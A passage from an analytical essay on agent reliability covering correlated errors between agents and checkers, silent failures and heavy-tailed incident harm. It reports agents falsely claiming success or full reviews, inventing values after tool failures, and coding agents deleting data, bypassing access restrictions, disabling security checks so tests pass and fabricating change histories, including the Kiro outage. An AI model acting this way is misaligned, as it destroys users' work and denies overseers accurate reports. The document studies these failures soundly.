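The agents got all 45 tasks right when the tools were only slow, so the tasks were not too hard. When a tool returned a slightly wrong result, they gave a wrong answer without any warning in 24 of 45 runs. They did much better with garbled results, which they usually ignored, relying on their own knowledge instead.

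When the tool never responded, the agents succeeded only in runs where they hadn't called it, so even their correct answers don't show that they detected the fault. Deployed agents often can't avoid their tools. A model can multiply 150 by 1.1 without a calculator, but it has to look up a customer's balance.

One result shows how an outage can produce false information. When the tool that supplied today's date was unreachable, the older models used 2023 as the current year and miscalculated how many years had passed since a historical event. A person reading the answer wouldn't have known that the tool was down.

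The experiment was small, and its models are now well behind the frontier. Newer models may check results more carefully. The faults also lasted for the whole run, so the experiment doesn't show how agents behave when a tool fails briefly and a retry would work. Iannillo also didn't test what happens when one agent passes a wrong answer to another.

### When false content spreads

Wrong data can also spread through ordinary software. During the AWS outage, customers could not open support cases because a system that supplied account data was returning invalid data. AWS had designed its support site to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but not if it returned invalid data. The agents in Iannillo's experiment had a similar weakness. Hochstein reports that the day after the Exchange outage began, services at a backup site of Workday, which makes payroll and personnel software, unexpectedly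 wrote to the company's live databases and left them inconsistent.

Suppose $k$ AI agents read each output, and each agent has a chance $a$ of accepting a wrong one and producing another wrong output from it. Each wrong output then leads to $ka$ more on average. The error eventually dies out if $ka$ is below 1, but tends to multiply if $ka$ is above 1, as long as there are more agents to read it.

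Iannillo's result for slightly wrong answers gives $a = 24/45$, or about 0.53. If one agent reads each output, an error leads to about two wrong outputs on average, counting the first. With three agents reading each output, the average rises to about 16 within four handovers. A check that lowered $a$ to 0.3 would reduce $ka$ to 0.9 in the three-reader case, and the error would eventually die out.

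These numbers are unsuitable for planning a real system because $a$, the chance that an agent accepts a false statement, varies so much. For slightly wrong answers, it was 4 in 15 for o3, the strongest of the three models, and 11 in 15 for the weakest. With two readers per output, the same error would die out among agents like o3 and multiply among agents like the weakest model. For garbled answers, $a$ was only 7 in 45 across the three models. An operator can read load and capacity off a monitor, but $a$ depends on the model, the task and how plausible the statement is. Agents may also make the same mistake without getting it from one another.

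Outage records are a poor guide to how false content spreads among agents and how to repair the damage. A load cascade ends when the load falls below capacity, but false content stays in the agents' records after every server is working again. If a program copies a wrong exchange rate into 500 invoices, someone can search for that rate and correct the invoices. If one agent uses the rate to write a sales forecast and another uses the forecast to cancel an order, the rate may no longer appear anywhere, and someone has to trace each decision back to find which ones were wrong.

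## Do several agents, or an agent and its checker, fail independently?

The sixth prediction is that adding a second agent or a checker will prevent fewer failures than it would if it failed independently of the first agent. Two agents can make the same mistake even if neither has seen the other's work. If they often do, a second agent that reviews refunds before the first one pays them will approve many of the incorrect refunds. This prediction comes from research on N-version programming, a technique that dates from the late 1970s.

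In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million, and at least two of three versions fail on about three in a million.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

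Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption in 1984. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program because a common set might have filtered out the faults they shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

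Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Jones calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases (*Reliability via N-version programming?*, Shape of Code, 2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Several students, for example, checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees and tested for only one. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did. The students' university made no difference, since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined occurred at both universities.

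The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, whose definitions of fault, error and failure engineers still use, and several of his former students. These critics called the process that Knight and Leveson's student programmers followed casual, and thought a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided, which matters because faults that look unrelated can still cause failures on the same input. A NASA-led group later tested 20 programs written by a method much closer to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

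Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed if most of its versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. They reasoned that a system also fails if it gives no answer when it should. One of the critics' objections was to this rule, and it matters more for agents than it did for missiles. A refund agent can ask a clerk when the answers differ, so three different wrong answers do much less harm than two agents agreeing on the wrong customer.

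In Knight and Leveson's data on N-version programming, a majority of three programs failed on about 40 cases in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. That is a big improvement, although the figure would have been about one if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that N-version programming is useless.

### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programmers who never meet can still write programs that fail together. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a version fails on input $x$, if someone picks the version at random from all those that programmers might write. Two separately written versions both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

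$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of $\theta$, which is never negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. The versions therefore fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others. (An agent that has failed a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason.)

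Suppose $\theta$ is 0.01 for 90% of inputs and 0.5 for the other 10%. A single version fails on 5.9% of inputs. Two versions both fail on $0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2$, or 2.5%, which is about seven times the 0.35% expected if they failed independently.

| | With these hard inputs | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Two versions both fail | 2.5% | 0.35% |
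| A majority of three fails | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Voting hardly helps here, because on a hard input each version is as likely to be wrong as right. If $\theta$ were above 0.5 on the hard inputs, a majority vote would be wrong on them more often than a single version.

Comparing two versions works better, as long as there is a safe action to take when they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red in that case. If two refund agents had the failure rates in the table and sent every disagreement to a clerk, at most 2.5% of refunds would go wrong without anyone noticing. The clerk would review about 7% of all requests.

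### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test.

| | Students, 1984 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
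| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often on average than the students', but a majority vote of three agents' programs failed about three times as often as a majority vote of three students' programs. The two experiments used different random cases, so this comparison is rough. Several of the agents' programs failed together on just a few hundred inputs, mostly because of one geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger than necessary.

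Using another company's agent made little difference to how often two programs failed on the same inputs. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems (55%).

Ron and colleagues regard the drop from 387 to 131 failures as strong evidence for N-version programming with agents. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been 173, and by their figures voting could have lowered that by at most about a third. Voting protects well against one bad program but much less against a mistake that many programs share.

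*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in a broader study, in which twelve models solved 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five solutions came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Telling a model to think step by step or to be unconventional had almost no effect on which tests it failed.

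### Shared errors between language models

When two models fail on the same question, they also often give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers doesn't expose the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

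*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The trend didn't hold on Nogueira and colleagues' programming problems, where the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways.

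Current frontier models share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. When one model made a mistake, another had about a 60% chance of making it too.

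Some of these shared errors could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make several correct models look wrong together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this with 15 models that estimated unknown quantities. Removing the doubtful answers, 5.5% of the total, changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

A higher correlation doesn't necessarily make a pair of models less useful. If two models are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

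$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The three frontier models had error rates of about 8%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so two of them were both wrong on about 5% of the questions. Hossain and colleagues also tested smaller open models, which had error rates of 34% and an error correlation of only 0.20. Two of those models were both wrong on about 16% of the questions.

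Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to examine the common advice to choose a checker from a different model family. They trained simple classifiers to judge from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

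If an agent and its checker are each wrong on 10% of requests, with a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 4.2% of requests. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that is wrong on only 5% of requests reduces it to 2.9%. The more accurate checker is therefore usually the better choice, even if it comes from the same company as the agent.

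Adding more models has a limit too, because no vote can be right when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models it tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A vote can also do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84% of the questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 91%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions, so on about 14% the vote was wrong even though at least one model had the correct answer.

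### Teams in which nobody checks

The theory so far assumes that each agent works as carefully in a group as it would alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning AI Teams* that this can be wrong. They compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

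The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, but only about five points with the weaker Opus 4.1 and one point with Sonnet 4.6, also a weaker model. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor way to predict how safely a team will work.

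Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts to find what went wrong. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program and to notice harm to patients. When they did notice harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Each programmer tended to stick to its own part. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

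Some changes to the teams helped:

| Change to the team (sepsis task, average over five models) | Gain in cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 12 (possibly chance) |
| A written safety specification from the manager | 15 |
| One agent in charge of the whole program's safety, free to edit any file | 26 |
| The safety specification and the agent in charge | 32 |

Across the same models, a single agent did 24 points better than an unchanged team. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Adding a reviewer may therefore achieve little unless it is clear who must test the finished result and has the authority to change it.

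All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks forced them to choose between two goals. A team with a clear goal may not become so careless, but companies do ask agents to be both careful and cheap.

### Checks that fail in other ways

Eckhardt and Lee's formula can be extended to two different kinds of check. If an agent fails on input $x$ with probability $\theta_A(x)$ and a check misses the mistake with probability $\theta_B(x)$, then

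$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if the check tends to miss mistakes on the same inputs where the agent tends to make them. It is usually positive when the agent and the check are similar models, but it can be zero or negative with a different kind of check.

In the earlier example, an agent failed on 5.9% of requests, and a second version of the same kind left 2.5% wrong. A simple rule that misses 20% of mistakes, on hard and easy requests alike, would leave $5.9\% \times 20\%$, or 1.2%, wrong. The rule leaves fewer errors because the second version, although it fails on only 5.9% of all requests, repeats more than 40% of the first one's mistakes.

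Ordinary software offers many checks that work without the model's judgement. A type check, for example, rejects a program that puts a customer's name where an amount of money belongs. Other examples are permissions and a rule that compares email addresses before a refund.

These checks can still miss the same errors as the agent. Both the model and the email rule could fail on a father and son who share a name and an email address. This is a particular risk for tests written by the agent that wrote the code. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suspect that people who write tests make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

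An operator can measure the overlap by collecting refunds that people have found to be wrong and counting how many the checker approves. Those refunds have to be the agent's own mistakes, because a checker like one of Hossain and colleagues' frontier judges would be wrong on only 8% of a random sample but would approve about 60% of the mistakes made by an agent built on another of those models.

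## Why do some failures go unnoticed for days or weeks?

When an agent refunds the wrong customer and its checker approves the refund, nobody may notice until the right customer complains. A failure is silent if it raises no alarm that a person can act on, and it can last for weeks even if the repair takes minutes. Operators of ordinary services know this problem well, because their monitors often don't measure what users experience.

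### Gray failure

Peng Huang and six other researchers introduced the term gray failure in 2017. According to *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019), they define it as a system appearing unhealthy to at least one application but healthy to its own monitor. In an example from The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), probes inside a data centre show a service working perfectly while an overloaded firewall has kept its users out for an hour. Drawing on their experience with Microsoft's cloud, Li and Huang argue in *Gray Failure* (2024) that these subtle faults tend to cause the major breakdowns there, because a cloud service can easily replace a part that has visibly failed.

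Gray failure can also lead engineers to investigate the wrong component. A virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud keeps its disk in a separate storage cluster and reaches it over the network. If a network fault cuts off the disk, the machine crashes, and the monitor may report the crash as a fault in the machine. Teams have blamed each other for such incidents because nobody had clear evidence of the cause.

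Few operators could write down in advance what a healthy answer from an agent looks like. This weakens the reviewer's objection that gray failures are just gaps in the specification. The reviewer argues that engineers would have built a check for healthy behaviour if they had written down what it is, which may be fair for a disk.

Hardware can fail in a similar way. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) describes 101 reports from 12 institutions of hardware that kept working, but far too slowly. In one case, a broken fan made the other fans run at full speed, and their vibration slowed the disks. In another, one network card dropped from a gigabit to a kilobit per second and slowed a cluster of 100 machines, because jobs waiting for it kept occupying slots on healthy machines. The early signs are often missed because devices retry or correct errors without reporting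 them.

Engineers pinpointed 1% of these faults within minutes, 13% within hours, 13% within days, 11% within weeks and 17% within months. The time is unknown for the other 45%. Just over half of the cases with a known time took weeks or months. These times measure how long engineers took to find the faulty part, so someone may have noticed the slowness much earlier. The engineers reported incidents they remembered vividly because the effects were so severe, and Gunawi and colleagues strongly believe that many more cases went unnoticed.

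### Twenty-two silent failures in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of silent failures in a working agent system, a personal assistant that runs on one Mac with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. It collects notes, writes digests and sends them to its user through WhatsApp and Discord. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator showed it working normally. At the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) and 827 further checks on its rules and settings.

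| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating system | 1 | An invalid character stopped the monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions about the set-up or the data | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without it for five days |
| Errors that vanish or lose their cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the user only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
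| Errors that become plausible false output | 4 | A digest announced a software release that never happened |
| Forgotten operational steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

Wu describes failures that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved some notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The system reserved that file for its own use, and any text in it made the model answer messages with a fixed code, which another program removed before sending. The user got no replies, although every component worked as designed. In the 60-day case, a Mac's security settings blocked both a backup to an external drive and the diagnostic tools, whose empty results looked normal. Wu found that how long a failure went unnoticed depended more on where the fault was than on how complex the code was. The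 faults that lasted longest were between components, where no test ran.

A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. Tests found almost none, but Wu included only silent failures, and a failure that a test had caught would not have been silent. The 70% may also be high because this operator was unusually attentive and set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would.

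Wu then reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would have prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, no check had ever covered the cause. The checks added afterwards would fully or largely block a repeat in 13 cases (87%). That is the operators' own judgement, though they test each new check by deliberately breaking what it protects.

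New forms of silent failure also kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, even as defences accumulated. Wu counted at least 28 occurrences within the 22 incidents, no two in the same form. One came from a repair, when a new retry program silently stopped about twenty scripts that used it. In another, 67 checks had passed every time for months although they contained no working code.

If other agent systems behave like this, their operators shouldn't expect repairs to reduce silent failures much. Eight weeks is a short period, though, and Wu gives no weekly counts. The system kept gaining features, which bring new faults, and its operators were probably getting better at noticing failures. Wu also reports that incidents became less frequent in the five weeks after the operators adopted a rule of removing old parts before adding new ones, which is hard to reconcile with a constant rate.

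All of this comes from one system with one human operator. He and an AI collaborator, Claude, ran the system, investigated the incidents and sorted them into classes, and no one independent checked their work. The mechanisms could easily occur elsewhere, but the percentages may be very different in another company's system.

### How an error page became an industry report

Wu calls the fourth class "fail-plausible", because the system turns an error into believable false output. The clearest case began with one malformed character:

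1. A nightly job used a model to pick out interesting points from about 290 notes, so that a later step could look for connections between them.
2. A malformed character in the collected text cut off one of the requests to the model.
3. The receiving program rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The job's logging function printed this message to the same stream as the results, and the script saved it in a cache as if it were a result.
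5. In the later step, a model received the error messages along with an instruction to find connections. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no crisis. The most important repair was a single operator in the code that sent error messages to a separate stream.

An ordinary program usually needs its input in a particular form. If it needs a price and receives "Bad JSON", it will probably crash or display the message, and someone can notice the problem either way. A language model accepts any text and writes a likely continuation. Text full of failed requests resembles news about a platform in trouble, so a model that has to produce a story from it may well report that the platform is in trouble. The story has the usual format and tone, so readers need to know something about the real Hugging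 Face to recognise it as false.

A simple script can do the same thing less convincingly. When the model call behind a weekly review failed, the system filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it, and nobody noticed for weeks.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 688 questions, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, using a tool that was made to fail every time. The model never misled the user when the tool reported an error, but it did in about 19% of cases when the tool reported "ok" and the value was missing or unreadable. In those cases it either stated a value or gave a false reason for not having one. The rate was highest, at 45.3%, when the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". That figure somewhat overstates the danger, because answers that only repeated the placeholder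 also counted as misleading.

The rate across both kinds of tool failure was 14.10%. It fell to 0.87% when Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a line marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is now old, and the tools were simulated. The instruction might not have prevented the invented crisis, because the model in that case received the words "HTTP Error 400" as material to analyse, with no sign that its own request had failed.

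### Runs that end with a false report

Operators often rely on an agent's final message to learn whether a run succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on simulated customer-service tasks and found that the agent claimed success in 36% of them. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result. AI judges detected the false claims poorly, mainly because they took confident language as evidence of success. The best judge scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

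Newer models also give false reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. (The study didn't ask whether any agent meant to deceive.)

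Tests can also pass despite security problems. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 of these silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks.

### Who notices failures in production?

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's generative AI services with its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in the generative AI services and 13.7% of those in the others. Part of the difference may be temporary, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But in 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned an invalid result without any error, and users were often the ones who noticed.

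Monitors detected about 74% of the 156 severe incidents from 2025 that Ranganathan and colleagues studied. About the same share produced a general server error, which is easy to detect. Neither study covers agents' actions, so they only partly support Wu's finding that people discover most silent failures.

*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a failure that no ordinary monitor would detect. Two processes handle the same conversation at once. Each reads the history, adds a message and saves the result, so the second save erases the first process's message. Every request returns success, and the model answers from an incomplete history. Pandey and Singh found the fault only because they were measuring how consistent the model's answers were.

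*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a later attempt to automate the human reader with a program that checks the assistant's output every day for signs of invented content. In a test, its fixed rules recognised all six known patterns but none of four new ones. In 16 of 24 past incidents, the output contained nothing for it to find. The program also had ten silent failures. In one, it reported that an intact article was cut off mid-word, because it had read only the first 2,000 characters.

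### Failure rates with missing failures

The reliability growth models assume that somebody notices every failure. Suppose instead that fault $i$ causes failures at rate $\lambda_i$, that people notice each of them with probability $d_i$, and that they repair the fault as soon as they notice one. The fault then has a chance of $e^{-d_i\lambda_i t}$ of still being there after time $t$, which gives

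$$\lambda_{\text{actual}}(t) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,e^{-d_i\lambda_i t}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{noticed}}(t) = \sum_i d_i\lambda_i\,e^{-d_i\lambda_i t}.$$

A fault whose failures nobody ever notices stays in the system forever and never appears in the data.

For example, suppose a service has 100 faults, each causing a failure once every 50 weeks on average. People notice every failure from 50 of the faults, but only one in 20 failures from the other 50.

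| Week | Actual failures per week | Noticed failures per week | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 52% |
| 50 | 1.32 | 0.42 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.04 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 7% |

After 200 weeks, noticed failures have fallen by 94% but actual failures by only 58%. A growth curve fitted to the noticed failures would be far too optimistic, and its error would grow over time, because repairs remove the faults that people can see. The operator couldn't tell how far off the curve is, because noticed failures would be nearly the same (1.00, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.02 per week) if the service had only the 50 visible faults.

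False alarms raise the failure count if an operator counts raw alerts. Wu's assistant once reported failed deliveries for eight hours because one of its two channels was down, although the other had delivered everything. A count of confirmed failures excludes false alarms, so it can only be too low.

Figures for how long failures go unnoticed have the same bias. In September 2026, Wu found that two jobs had been saving worthless notes for about five months. The program that stored the notes had discarded their content and reported success 327 times. Going by its dates, this failure was already under way during the first study, which missed it because nobody knew about it yet. At least one failure from those eight weeks therefore went unnoticed for longer than the 60-day maximum in the first study.

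An operator can estimate the share of failures that its alarms miss by having people check a random sample of all runs, including those that raised no alarm. If a sample of 1,000 runs contains 20 failures and 8 of them raised an alarm, the alarms catch about 40% of failures, and the true failure rate is about 2.5 times the recorded one. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for that factor runs from about 1.6 to 5. The reviewers would also have to check the accounts and files that the agent changed, because an agent can issue a wrong refund and still send the customer a good message.

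## What do the records of agent incidents show?

Even with a complete count of failures, an operator wouldn't know how much harm to expect, because a wrong refund may cost 80 euros and a wrong deletion can stop a company's business for days. The last of the seven predictions is that harm from agents will be heavy-tailed, with a few incidents making up much of the total. Public records of agent incidents now allow a first, rough test of this prediction, but ordinary outage records show how easily such data can mislead.

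### Why average repair times are unstable

The Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID, collects public reports of software outages. In 2021 it held 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, dating back to 2008, according to ITOps Times. The outage durations are strongly skewed, with a tail of very long outages, so the researchers concluded that a mean doesn't represent them well. Many companies nevertheless judge their operations by mean time to repair. Slides from a USENIX talk show similar distributions at three companies, with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents.

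A year later, The VOID recommended no longer using mean time to repair. It added that people can learn little about an incident from its duration, partly because it is hard to decide when an incident starts or stops. For example, the AWS outage of October 2025 lasted 2 hours 37 minutes if it ended when AWS repaired the original fault, and 14½ hours if it ended when everything worked again.

A common model for heavy-tailed durations is the Pareto curve, on which the chance that an outage lasts longer than $t$ is

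$$P(T > t) = \left(\frac{t_{\min}}{t}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Suppose every outage of a service lasts at least 10 minutes and $\alpha$ is 1.5. About one outage in three then lasts longer than 20 minutes, one in 32 longer than 100 minutes, and one in 1,000 longer than 1,000 minutes. The long-run mean is 30 minutes.

The table simulates five years of this service, with ten outages a year. The random numbers are successive pairs of digits of π, so anyone can repeat it. (The first pair, 14, becomes 0.145, and the duration is $10 \times 0.145^{-2/3}$, or 36 minutes.)

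| Year | Longest outage (minutes) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18 | 19 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 | 19 |
| 3 | 45 | 15 | 19 |
| 4 | 62 | 19 | 28 |
| 5 | 93 | 24 | 32 |

The mean is two-thirds higher in the fifth year than in the first, even though nothing about the service changes. A manager who watched only the mean would conclude that repairs had become much slower. One additional outage of 23 hours and 50 minutes in the fifth year would have raised the mean from 32 to 159 minutes, but the median only from 24 to 25.

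Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) runs a similar experiment with invented repair times, comparing a thin-tailed and a heavy-tailed distribution with the same mean. In the heavy-tailed case, more data helps less than one would hope. A Pareto distribution has infinite variance when its shape parameter $\alpha$ is 2 or less, so the average settles very slowly. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, there is no finite mean for it to settle on. Real outages may not follow a Pareto distribution, since distributions with lighter tails can also produce skewed data.

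Financial losses can behave the same way. An operator who has recorded 50 small losses from an agent's mistakes may still know little about the expected loss, because the next incident could cost more than all 50 together.

### 547 failures of coding tools

One of the largest collections of harmful agent failures comes from GitHub, where users of coding tools file public reports called issues. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 16,586 issues from the official pages of 13 models and tools, including Claude Code. A vote among three open-weight language models narrowed these to 789 possible safety failures. The lead author and two trained annotators then read the 789 and removed set-up errors, feature requests and bugs without practical consequences. They confirmed 547 failures, about 3% of the original issues.

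"Safety" here means unintended harm during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. The most common problem was breaking an explicit instruction, which agents did in 221 of the incidents. In 134 they destroyed data, code or system files without authorisation, and in 100 they got around an access restriction. An incident could be counted under more than one problem.

The annotators also rated each incident's severity:

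| Rating | Meaning | Example | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | Thousands of lines of working code deleted | 150 |
| High | Severe, but recoverable with a lot of manual work | An invented change history that hid an error | 176 |
| Medium, low or negligible | From silent damage down to matters of style | Security checks switched off so that tests pass | 221 |

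Nearly 60% of the incidents were of high or critical severity, and 170 of the 547 involved data loss. These figures cover only reported incidents, and people are more likely to report a deleted project than a poorly named variable. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers over-represent severe failures, and that their data can't show how likely an agent is to fail on any given kind of task.

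The ratings also can't show whether the harm is heavy-tailed, because the top rating, "critical", covers too wide a range. One critical incident was an oversized cloud database that cost a developer $2,400 over six months, when the whole set-up should have cost about $30. A company that lost every customer record would get the same rating. (The database incident also fits the definition of "critical" poorly, since the harm built up over half a year.) More than a quarter of the incidents are rated critical, but measuring harm in money or lost hours might have put just a handful far above the rest.

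Money would be a better unit, and 48 of the incidents did involve a financial loss. If all 48 reports gave an amount $x_i$ above some minimum $x_{\min}$, and the amounts followed a Pareto curve, an analyst could estimate the tail as

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(x_i/x_{\min})},$$

with a standard error of about $\hat\alpha/\sqrt{n}$. For an estimate of 1.5 from 48 losses, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 1.9. On a Pareto curve, the worst 1% of incidents cause a share of $0.01^{\,1-1/\alpha}$ of the total loss. That is about two-thirds at $\alpha = 1.1$ and 11% at $\alpha = 1.9$, so even complete figures for all 48 would leave the seventh prediction largely open.

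The choice of sources also affects which faults appear. Al Hasan and Biswas left out six agent frameworks because most issues in those frameworks concerned interface bugs, local set-up and API errors. Shah and colleagues included such faults and found that infrastructure faults were the largest group. When Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 incidents more closely, they attributed nine to the model and six to the scaffold, but 15 is too few to conclude much about the rest.

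### Amazon and the Kiro outage

News reports give more detail about single incidents, but the companies involved often dispute the reports. In mid-December 2025, an AWS service that customers use to examine their cloud costs had a 13-hour interruption. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, which cites four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change the system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as their users, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would.

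Amazon called the outage "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions and leading to no customer inquiries. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

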